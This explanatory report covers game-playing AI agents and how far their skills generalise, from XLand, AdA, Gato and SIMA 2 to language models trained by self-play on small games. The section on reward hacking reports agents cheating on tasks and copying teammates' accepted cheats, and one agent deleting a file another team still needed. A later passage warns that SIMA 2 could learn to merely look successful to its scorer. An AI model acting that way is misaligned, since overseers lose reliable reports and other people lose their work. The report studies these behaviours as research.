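The first view is right about the process, because the rule that spreads the value of a reward back to earlier actions can explain both the loop in the CoastRunners lagoon and the tunnel in Breakout. People admired the tunnel because it also served the purpose of the game. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence counts only reward, so it does not distinguish between the two, and in CoastRunners it would rank the circling agent above human players.

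Some of these exploits took much more invention than others. The yellow mold trick is a long chain of steps that leads to a reward in a way nobody expected. Staying near some flowers takes very little invention, because the rewards keep coming. Even the mold trick does not require the agent to understand why it works, since trial and error is enough to find it. These exploits also depend on the details of one game, such as where the targets stand or how quickly a shield recovers. They are evidence of effective search, but they give no reason to expect good play in a different game.

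The view that the agents had no grasp of the purpose is also correct as a description. Nothing in the boat's behaviour depended on the race having a finish. But it is a weak argument about what such agents could learn, because nobody had given the boat's agent any information about the purpose. Human players know about races from outside the game, and they may exploit a glitch for fun while knowing that it isn't how the game is meant to be played. A fair test would give an agent enough information to work out the purpose and then see whether it acted accordingly.

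### Reward hacking in current models

Today's general models come closer to such a test, since they can read instructions and have learned from text what most tasks are for, but they still exploit flaws in scoring. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The margins of error are wide, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the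 best and the worst is far too large to be chance.

Unlike the loop in the lagoon, cheating by these models can carry over to new tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on agents built from six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Some agents then saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. On a new problem, with no examples in view, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work.

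## XLand and its successors: one agent trained on a very large set of games

The CoinRun agents ran past the coin because it had been in the same place in every training level. One remedy is more varied training. DeepMind took this much further with XLand, a simulated world in which software generates the games as well as the levels, and trained a single agent to play them. Later agents learned new rules during play, combined games with conversation and robot control, or started from a language model. These agents can play games that were not in their training, though how new those games are is debatable.

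### How many levels are enough?

CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates an almost endless supply of levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) used Procgen to measure how much variety an agent needs. They trained each agent for 200 million steps on a set of 100 to 100,000 levels, then tested it on levels from the full range. With small sets, the agents did much better on the training levels than on new ones in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap.

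Another experiment imitated Atari games, where the levels always come in the same order. The agents started at level 1, moved on whenever they succeeded, and went back to level 1 after a failure. They rarely got beyond level 20, but in most games they became competent at the first several levels. When Cobbe and colleagues put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

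Larger networks also learned faster and performed better on new levels. The small network design from DeepMind's 2015 Atari work learned almost nothing.

Each Procgen agent still played only one game. The levels changed but the goal did not.

### Games written as combinations of relations

XLand varies the goal as well. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), each task combines a world, one or two other players, and a goal for every player. The world is a walled landscape of floors and ramps containing cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Players can carry objects, and each has a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

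Goals consist of simple relations: one thing is near another, on a floor, in view, or in a player's hand. Applied to the objects, players and floors, these give 212 basic statements, such as "I am holding the purple sphere". A goal in the test games has up to three options, each requiring up to three statements to be true or false. For example:

(I hold the purple sphere AND I am near the yellow pyramid) OR (the black cube is on the orange floor)

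If a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0, the reward at each step is

reward = highest value among the options, where an option's value is the lowest among its statements

An agent that holds the sphere far from the pyramid scores min(1, 0) = 0 on the first option. If the black cube is on the orange floor, the second option is worth 1, so the reward is max(0, 1) = 1. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the agent earns a point for each step on which its goal is met.

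Hide-and-seek can be defined with one statement per player. The seeker's goal is "I see my opponent" and the hider's is "my opponent does not see me". With three options of three statements each, Stooke and colleagues calculate that more than 10³⁷ different two-player games are possible.

The agent receives an image of what is in front of it and an encoding of its own goal. It does not receive the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to recognise from the image that it has succeeded.

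### Selecting tasks and training successors

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The training program therefore runs each proposed task ten times with the current agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. In one configuration, it keeps the task only if the agent beats the random player by at least 2 points every time, the agent never scores above 450, and the random player averages less than 5. As the agent improves, tasks that were too hard become suitable and others become too easy. In one experiment, removing this selection reduced the agents' scores on their weaker games by about 65%.

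DeepMind trained several agents at once, each with its own task-selection settings, and replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones, as it had done for Capture the Flag. It trained five generations of agents this way. Each generation after the first spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly by imitating the previous generation's best agent, which also became an opponent or partner in its games.

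The first two generations had a special reward for exploring:

exploration reward = |goal reward now − goal reward one step earlier|

In the first two generations, agents earned a point for achieving their goal and another for undoing it. This gave them a reason to keep changing the world, whereas the ordinary reward encourages an agent to leave things alone once it has succeeded. Later generations received the ordinary reward.

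### Comparing scores across games

A good player might satisfy one goal for 800 steps and another for only 40, so an average of raw scores would mostly reflect the easier games. Stooke and colleagues divided each score by the best score a mixture of existing agents could achieve on the same goal. They then ranked each agent's results by game, from worst to best, and calculated percentiles.

The measure favours broad competence over narrow expertise. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile up to the median and strictly higher at one or more of them. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 on 40% of games and zero on the rest, while agent B scores 0.3 on all of them. A has the higher average, 0.36, but B ranks higher because A scores zero at every percentile up to the median.

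On the held-out games, the final agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. These percentages are relative to earlier agents, not people, so they can exceed 100%. DeepMind also emphasised that the agent earned some reward in every test game that was not impossible, but one point out of a possible 900 was enough to count.

### Hide-and-seek, ramps and trial and error

The clearest results come from 42 hand-written tasks, on which the final agent averaged 585 points. They included hide and seek and a version of Capture the Flag with cubes as flags, and the agent had not trained on either game. As a hider, it moved away from the seeker and often put a ramp between them. As a seeker, it stayed close to its opponent. In Capture the Flag, it usually returned home with the opponent's cube, which the best fourth-generation agent often failed to do.

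Stooke and colleagues describe three games in detail. In one, the agent was carrying a black pyramid to the orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere. Putting the pyramid next to the sphere would also satisfy its goal, and the agent switched to that option just after its internal estimate of the return from the sphere rose sharply.

In another game, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor, but there was no ramp. The training program never generated such a world. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In the third game, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near the other two, while keeping those two apart. It rearranged the cubes for most of a minute, then left them alone once the arrangement was right.

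The agent's use of the slab resembles the use of ramps in OpenAI's hide-and-seek, but it happened in a task the agent had not practised. It may still have been luck. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) says that the agents' behaviours "often appear to be accidental", although they occur consistently. The habit of moving things around is only partly emergent, since the first two generations earned reward for changing whether their goal was met, and later generations learned by imitating them. Stopping at the right moment is more impressive. The researchers could usually tell from the network's internal activity whether the goal was met, even though the agent never received its reward as an input.

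The agent also failed at some tasks. When a chasm separated it from its target, it fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained a trap like that. The agent could build one ramp but not the several that some tasks required. And it could not lead another player to a particular floor, even though that player was following it.

Half an hour of extra training (100 million steps), done separately on each of a selection of the hand-written tasks, raised the agent's average score from 39% of the maximum to 77%, and the agent learned to lead the other player. Agents that started from scratch reached 9% in the same time and got no reward on most tasks. This is much stronger transfer than OpenAI found in its hide-and-seek agents.

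### How new were the held-out games?

The software rejected any training game that was identical to a test game or differed from one only in the colours of the objects. But the training and test games used the same physics, controls, objects and 212 statements. Hide-and-seek was new only as a combination. During training, the agent had played games in which its goal was to see the other player, while that player was trying to do something else.

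Outside commentators disagreed about how much XLand matters. TechTalks' *Is DeepMind's new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* concluded that agents with enough varied experience generalise to other tasks "in the same environment". Sathyanaraya Raghavachary, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the site that XLand was "more of the same", and that agents would not need 200 billion steps of training if they understood the structure of their tasks. Chris Nicholson, who ran a reinforcement learning company, compared the agents to toddlers, who learn to grasp things and then use that skill for many purposes.

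Stooke and colleagues deliberately kept the physics and controls the same so that skills from one game would be useful in the next. Training also could not have produced some of the hand-written tasks. The agent played about 700,000 games, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so memorisation can't explain its test results.

The XLand agent learned to combine familiar relations in new ways, which no Atari or Go agent had done. However, its failures with the chasm and the multiple ramps show how much it depended on what its training worlds had in common. On Chollet's account, even a very large set of games built from the same parts has a lower generalization difficulty than games with unfamiliar rules.

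### AdA: learning hidden rules within minutes

The XLand agent was always given its goal, and the rules of its world never changed. Two years later, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, for a new version of XLand whose rules vary from task to task. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The software can hide some or all of the rules from the player.

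In one task, the agent has to hold a black cube, which it must first create by bringing the right pair of objects together. If it brings the wrong pair together, they disappear and the task is impossible until the next attempt.

AdA gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world resets after every attempt, but AdA keeps its memory, a transformer that can draw on earlier observations, actions and rewards. The network's weights stay fixed across attempts, so everything AdA learns about a new task is in this memory.

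The agent acquired this ability to learn by training on a pool of 25 billion tasks, with one to six attempts at each. An agent that discovers a rule in its first attempts and remembers it collects more reward in the later ones, so training reinforces experimenting and remembering. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because a slow learning process produces a faster one.

AdA did better with more attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. In the black cube task, it tried different combinations until it found the right one, then collected the objects by shorter routes. With eight attempts, it did nearly as well as a copy with extra training on the test tasks.

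Bauer and colleagues also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. Both improved with more attempts, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as the human one. Thirteen attempts at even the longest tasks take less than nine minutes. The human players reported that the game lagged, so the researchers divided each group's scores by its own maximum. This also removed any difference in final skill from the scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how fast AdA improves than of how well it plays.

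AdA and people differed more on individual tasks. People could use one object as a tool to push another, but AdA could not, and such situations were extremely rare in its training. People failed some tasks that AdA solved, probably because they found the controls difficult.

AdA's fast learning had limits. When trained with up to six attempts per task, it stopped improving after about 13 attempts. When trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory, it kept learning for more than half an hour. Human demonstrations helped with some tasks but could not make up for gaps in the training tasks.

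### Gato: one network that learned by imitation

DeepMind had meanwhile built a different kind of general agent, Gato. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained this single network on 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, control a robot arm, caption images and hold a conversation. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists it as having 1.2 billion parameters.

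Gato works like a language model. Its designers converted text, images, button presses and robot movements into one long sequence of units called tokens, and trained the network to predict the next one:

loss = −Σ m × log p(correct next token)

Here p is the probability the network gave the correct token, and m is 1 for text and action tokens and 0 for all others. If the recorded player moved left, the loss is 0.69 when Gato gave "left" a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 when it gave 0.9.

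This formula contains no reward. Gato learned to play by copying records of agents that already played well. The 2022 survey *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning by Transformer* describes these records as "near-optimal" and notes that Gato also needs examples of expert play as a prompt when tested. Its skill at games is therefore not emergent in the sense used here.

One of its authors, Nando de Freitas, nevertheless wrote on Twitter in May 2022 that "the game is over" and that progress toward general AI now depended only on scale, by which he meant better data, memory and efficiency as well as larger models. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that larger models still made elementary errors and that nobody had shown scale would remove them.

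Gato could not settle this argument because, although it showed that one network can store many skills, a larger network trained in the same way would still need someone to demonstrate each new skill. Its successor in robotics, described in *RoboCat* (2023), was about the same size and trained by the same procedure. It needed between 100 and 1,000 human demonstrations for each new real-world task, after which it could generate more practice data for itself.

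### SIMA 2: a language model that plays

In 2024, Google DeepMind introduced SIMA, an agent that followed simple instructions such as "Go to the campfire" in many commercial 3D games. It could not reason about its actions or answer in words, and it often failed in new situations or when given new instructions. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is built on Google's language model Gemini. It can discuss a plan with the user and carry out instructions with several steps.

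The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that sees the screen and produces text, which software converts into key presses and mouse movements. Its developers trained a small version of Gemini to imitate gameplay, most of it recorded from people, in seven commercial games and three research environments. They mixed in some of Gemini's original training data so that the model would keep its language and reasoning abilities.

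The developers report that SIMA 2 came much closer to human performance than SIMA had, and that it could carry out tasks in games it had not trained on. They tested this second ability in two games. One was Minecraft, with 50 tasks in combat, mining and crafting. Gemini had probably learned a lot about Minecraft from the internet, so this tested whether SIMA 2 could put that knowledge into practice. The other was ASKA, a game about building a Viking village. It only became available in June 2024, so Gemini was less likely to know it well.

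Testing SIMA 2 on ASKA answers one objection but is open to the one raised against XLand. ASKA involves gathering resources, making tools, building and fighting, all of which SIMA 2 had practised elsewhere. Valheim, one of SIMA 2's training games, is also about Viking survival. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, warn that an agent may succeed in an entirely new game by using skills common to many games, like navigation, rather than by working out unfamiliar rules.

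SIMA 2 can also practise without human players. One Gemini model proposes tasks, another model scores SIMA 2's attempts, and SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts. It learned new skills this way in unfamiliar games and in worlds produced by Genie 3, a model that generates scenes a player can move through. This removes the need to program a reward for every game, but it makes the agent dependent on the scoring model. An agent could learn merely to look successful, as the robot hand trained on human judgments did.

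An XLand agent had to learn from experience even that ramps lead upward, whereas SIMA 2 is built on a language model and starts with a great deal of what people have written about tools, buildings and games. That knowledge makes SIMA 2 more useful but also makes its success in a new game harder to interpret.

More play does not automatically add general ability either. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues tested 120 combinations of data volume, variety of worlds and model size. A greater variety of worlds helped models in related worlds but brought only limited gains in distant ones. Skill with the controls transferred more widely than knowledge of particular worlds.

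Large models are also slow. On four sets of games, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the games kept running while it computed its next action. A much smaller model trained on gameplay lost 4.4 points and scored 29.5.

### From new goals to new kinds of task

The XLand agent coped well when its goal changed partway through a game, which had never happened in training. In 500 simple tasks where the researchers made this change, the agent did almost as well as one that had the new goal from the start. Changes to the landscape caused problems mainly when they broke a pattern that had held throughout training, as the chasm did.

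These are the first agents described here to play new games zero-shot, and AdA could also work out hidden rules. But XLand's agents always received a description of their goal, and SIMA 2 received instructions. In ARC-AGI-3, a later set of games, agents receive no description of the rules or goals.

The XLand agent and AdA could do nothing outside their simulated worlds. Gato could also hold conversations and control robots, but it learned to do so from separate training data, not from playing games. SIMA 2 likewise got its general knowledge from Gemini rather than from games.

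Each XLand agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps, equivalent to about 845 years of continuous play. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, or roughly 420 years. This training enabled AdA to learn a new task in minutes, which earlier agents could not do. Under Chollet's measure, the training would count as prior knowledge for each new task.

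## Language models trained on small games: whether the practice improves mathematics

Researchers tested most of the agents described so far only on games, and even the transfer tests in hide-and-seek stayed inside the simulator. Language models allow a wider test because the same network can play a game and answer a mathematics question. In 2025, two groups trained small models on simple games, without any mathematics problems, and the models' mathematics scores rose. Later experiments produced similar gains in some models but not others. These later results suggest that games mostly help models use reasoning they had already learned from text.

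### Self-play in three text games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game against themselves. Kuhn poker has only three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. In the negotiation game, two players trade resources, such as wheat and wood, that are worth different amounts to each of them.

One model plays both sides, and the prompt tells it which player it is. On each turn, it writes out some reasoning and then a move. It is rewarded only at the end of the game, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and nobody grades the reasoning itself. Training makes the model more likely to produce the text it wrote as the winner and less likely to produce the text it wrote as the loser.

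Some positions at the table are better than others. The first player has an advantage in tic-tac-toe, for instance, so winning from that side is weaker evidence of good play. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average, b, of the results for each game and side, and train on

advantage = result − b

If the first player's average score is 0.4, subtracting it makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within about 200 updates, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

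The researchers tested five models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions on science and general knowledge. The first three models in the table are "base" models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The group averages, in percent, are calculated from the individual scores that Liu and colleagues report.

| Model | Mathematics, before → after | Science and knowledge, before → after | All eight tests, before → after |
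|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.4 → 42.9 | 38.9 → 49.3 | 34.0 → 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.1 → 48.5 | 46.9 → 52.9 | 39.5 → 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.6 → 31.3 | 26.5 → 41.6 | 25.8 → 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.6 → 20.7 | 39.7 → 41.3 | 23.9 → 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.0 → 64.4 | 52.9 → 54.3 | 60.4 → 61.8 |

For comparison, the small models learned to imitate 25,000 winning games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself. This raised the average of Qwen3-4B-Base to 39.7, but self-play raised it to 44.5 and was better on all eight tests. Imitating 52,000 games gave the same average as 25,000. Imitation made the DeepSeek model, which already reasoned well, worse, and its average fell to 58.3.

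The choice of opponent also affected the test scores. When Qwen3-4B-Base learned Kuhn poker by self-play, its average on the eight tests rose to 43.4. When it trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its average ended at 33.4, slightly below where it began, although it learned to win most of its games. This difference is some of the best evidence in the paper that the gain does not come merely from practice writing answers in the required format.

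### Counting three habits of reasoning

To find out what the trained model had learned, Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to find recurring patterns in samples of the trained model's reasoning. GPT-4.1 then labelled 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers spot-checked the labels by hand.

Kuhn poker illustrates what GPT-4.1 was counting. Suppose a player holds the jack, the lowest card, and the opponent bets. A player who works through the cases sees that folding loses the one chip already in the pot, while calling always loses two. In expected value, calling is worth 0 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −2 and folding is worth −1, so the player should fold.

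Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Pattern recognition appeared in 35% and 45%, and expected-value calculation in 78% and 28%. Liu and colleagues treat these figures as rates of transfer, but the figures only measure how common each habit was in each setting. Splitting a problem into cases is a standard technique that the model must have seen many times in pretraining, so it could be equally common in both settings without any transfer. An increase during training is better evidence of transfer. In one example, the model early on answered a three-part astronomy question in a single block of text, and later took the parts one by one and got them right.

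A model can also carry a habit from games to mathematics and use it incorrectly. In one of the paper's examples of transfer, the model has to average an expression containing B × C over all the ways of assigning six numbers to six letters. It multiplies the average of B by the average of C, which is wrong because a number assigned to B is no longer available for C. With just the numbers 1 and 2, B × C is always 2, but the model's method gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

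### Snake, rotated objects and visual mathematics

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. In positions from Snake, the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In a second game, it saw two views of an object and had to tell whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. It earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. It therefore learned from individually marked answers, whereas the model in SPIRAL learned from winning or losing whole games.

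The trained model then played seven Atari games it had not practised. Its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders account for 895 of the 998 extra points. Its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0, and its Pong score stayed at −26.

After training on games, the model's average score on three sets of mathematics problems with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. The same starting model reached 50.1% when trained on mathematics instead. The gain from game training was much larger on arithmetic questions about scenes of simple 3D objects, where the score rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. Training on Snake positions described only in words produced nearly all of this gain, so better visual perception can't be the main reason for it.

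Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reasoning hints for the game prompts, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. After training on Snake alone, the model scored 49.4% in visual mathematics with the hints and 48.0% without them, so most of the small improvement in mathematics depended on mathematical hints.

### Stratagem: rewarding reasoning that might transfer

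Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *STRATAGEM* why a model might get better at games but learn little that is useful elsewhere. The first is that a win rewards everything the model wrote, however it chose its moves. A model that bets because "King beats Queen" gets the same reward for a win as one that compares expected values, but only the second approach is useful in mathematics. The second reason is that the rules of a game stay the same throughout, while in a mathematics problem each result can change what needs to be done next.

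Their remedy is to have GPT-4 score the reasoning in a sample of the games and to change the advantage to

new advantage = advantage × φ + 0.2 × ψ

The score φ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is. The score ψ runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays consistent from turn to turn. A win with an advantage of 0.6 counts as 0.8 if both scores are 1. If the model relied entirely on rules of thumb for that game and its reasoning deteriorated, φ is 0 and ψ is −1, so the same win counts as −0.2 and training makes the model less likely to produce that text.

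Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 31.1 on the same six mathematics tests before training, 35.0 after ordinary self-play and 41.8 with Stratagem. Some of the tests are very small. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 10% to 20% means three more correct answers. Unlike SPIRAL's reward, Stratagem's does not come only from the game, so the habits that GPT-4 scores highly are not emergent.

Feng and colleagues partially replicated the result for ordinary self-play, but with a smaller gain. Using SPIRAL's official code, they found an improvement of about 4 points in mathematics, where Liu and colleagues had found more than 10. On problems from the AMC, another competition, the score fell from 50% to 45%. The groups also measured different scores for the model before training on games. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, Liu and colleagues measured 73.4%, Feng and colleagues 65.8%, and Molfetta,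 Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, 56.4%. These differences are larger than the 4.8 points that SPIRAL's games added on that test, so scores can only be compared safely within one paper.

### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards carry no information. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when researchers trained it on mathematics problems and rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports the same contrast between Qwen and Llama in a replication.

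Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model's pretraining data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another explanation is that clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the model, favours ways of answering that the model already uses most often, such as reasoning in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two stages of the same OLMo-2 model learned differently from identical answers with identical random rewards. The difference must therefore come from what each had learned before.

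SPIRAL's largest gains were in Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a close relative of one of them, also improved when trained with incorrect rewards. A higher score from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it learned anything from the games.

Two results are reasons not to dismiss the game experiments altogether. When Xie and colleagues trained their model on Snake with randomly chosen moves marked as correct, its average over three groups of tests barely changed, from 49.1% to 49.4%, while training with correct labels raised it to 62.3%. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, where SPIRAL raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 6.2% to 13.3%. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from training against an opponent that moves at random, but this is a different kind of control, because better play still earns more reward.

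### Later experiments with other games and models

Molfetta and colleagues tested whether language models that get better at games also get better at mathematics, as one would expect if games taught reasoning. They found that it depends on the model. They trained programs similar to MuZero on four board games, turned the programs' searches into written explanations, and used these to train language models. They then tested the models on 15 other games and six sets of mathematics problems.

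| Model | Games won, before → after | Mathematics, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% → 45% | 24.1 → 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 45% → 55% | 48.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 53.7% → 62.7% | 74.9 → 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% → 50% | 19.5 → 19.2 |

With long reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B became clearly better at unfamiliar games but no better at mathematics. The large gain in mathematics by Qwen3-4B-Base did not require expert play, since explanations from a simple rule-based bot raised its score to 33.9.

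Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, tested whether the training text had to come from games. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's play in SPIRAL's three games raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5 to 60.6. Training it instead on the same amount of the larger model's reasoning about logic, spatial and mathematics problems raised the average to 60.8. In Mistral-Nemo, a model from another family, the games lowered the average from 43.1 to 42.7, while the other problems raised it to 53.7. Self-play after imitation added 0.2 to 1.9 points in the four models tested.

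The same study also has evidence in favour of games. Li and colleagues had a language model write 26 more games. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 in mathematics after learning to imitate play in this larger collection, compared with 40.6 after training on the non-game problems, even though 43% of those problems were competition mathematics. More variety in the games helped even when the amount of play stayed the same.

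This kind of practice has also helped a model outside the Qwen family. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a version of OLMo3-7B on four kinds of logic puzzle. The share of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 23% after it imitated puzzle solutions, to 29% after RL, and to 36% when the researchers also rewarded unusual correct solutions. The model could therefore solve some problems that it had previously failed on every attempt. The researchers deliberately chose a model that already knew mathematics, and they attribute the gain to better searching and checking.

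That account probably explains the self-play results too. Tic-tac-toe can't teach a model algebra, but practice can make the model more likely to consider alternatives and check its work before answering. This would also explain why base models gain most and models with extensive training in reasoning gain little. Bringing out an existing ability can still be valuable, because a model can't solve a problem with knowledge it never uses. When Liu and colleagues added self-play after training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, its average on the eight tests rose from 46.0 to 47.9, so games may provide some useful practice that mathematics problems do not.

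### Results on the four tests

Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the win rate of SPIRAL's model fell only from 53.9% to 50.1% when Kuhn poker had five cards instead of three, but it fell from 54.3% to 27.3% when the tic-tac-toe board grew to 5 by 5.

The model also improved at games it had not practised. In Pig Dice, where players decide when to stop rolling, its win rate rose from 0.2% to 99.8%, but the standard instruction-trained version of the model, without SPIRAL's games, won 97.6%. The SPIRAL-trained model had a larger lead over that version in Snake, where it won 31.6% of games compared with 25.2%, and in a game of deception, where it won 84.0% compared with 75.5%.

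These experiments are the first evidence in this report that playing games can improve an agent's performance outside games. The improvement extends beyond mathematics. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 text games. It then did better on a varied set of automatically generated reasoning problems than versions trained on mathematics or code. The evidence is still limited to small models and written tests, and the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

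SPIRAL trained its models for 400 updates of 128 samples each, which took about 25 hours on eight processors for the smallest model. That is very little practice compared with the millions of games played in Go or hide-and-seek, but the models had already learned language and mathematics in pretraining.

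## Minecraft: a diamond found by learning from scratch, and a dragon beaten by general coding agents

In Minecraft, players gather materials, make tools and try to survive in a randomly generated world of one-metre blocks. AI researchers have used two of the game's goals as challenges: mining a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, and killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. DreamerV3, a learning method from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, found diamonds by trial and error. It had no examples of human play, so it had to find out for itself that trees give wood. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that four coding agents had killed the dragon. The agents were not built for Minecraft, but they started with much of what people have written about the game.

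### Practising inside a learned model

AlphaGo Zero could search ahead because its developers had given it the exact rules of Go. DreamerV3 starts without the rules of Minecraft, so it learns to predict what will happen. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes three neural networks that train at the same time: a world model, a critic and an actor.

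The world model compresses each screen into a set of codes. It uses these codes, its memory of earlier screens and the agent's action to predict the next codes, the next reward and whether the game will continue. Training compares these predictions with what happened. The model also has to redraw the image from the codes, which forces it to keep the information the image contained.

The agent can then practise without playing the game. It starts from a recorded situation and imagines the next 15 steps, with the actor choosing the actions and the world model predicting the results. The critic estimates the return, including rewards that would come after the 15 steps. Its training target for each imagined step is

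target = r + γ × [0.05 × critic's estimate + 0.95 × target one step later]

Suppose an imagined action earns a reward of 1, the critic estimated the return at 2, and the target one step later is 4. With γ at 0.997, the new target is 1 + 0.997 × (0.1 + 3.8), or about 4.9. Because this is higher than the critic's estimate of 2, training makes the action more likely and raises the estimate. When the agent plays the real game, the actor picks an action without looking ahead.

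Imagined practice lets an agent learn more from each real experience. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 trained on about 32 recorded steps for every new one. In tests on 14 other tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct the images, and less on learning to predict rewards. Much of what the world model learns is therefore about the environment in general, although the researchers did not transfer that knowledge from one game to another.

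### Twelve rewards on the way to a diamond

A player has to make a series of tools before mining a diamond. The researchers gave DreamerV3 1 point for each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and finally the diamond. They also subtracted 0.01 points for each heart of health the agent lost and added them back when it recovered.

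The agent could hardly have found a diamond without these intermediate rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.997, its effective horizon is 333 steps, or about 17 seconds of play. A diamond 20 minutes away is 24,000 steps away, so at the start of the game its reward would be multiplied by 0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻³², which is effectively zero. The rewards for logs and pickaxes lead the agent along a route that people already knew.

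The rewards also limit how much of the agent's behaviour is emergent. Making a pickaxe is not emergent, because it earns a point directly. But each item earns a point only once per game, and some tools need several pieces of the same material. The agent learned to collect the extra pieces even though they earned no points themselves.

Hafner's team trained ten agents for 100 million steps each, and every one found at least one diamond. Three other learning methods, PPO, IMPALA and Rainbow, got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond. At the end of training, Hafner's agents still found diamonds in only 0.4% of games, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023). They averaged 9.1 points per game, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, the best of the other methods.

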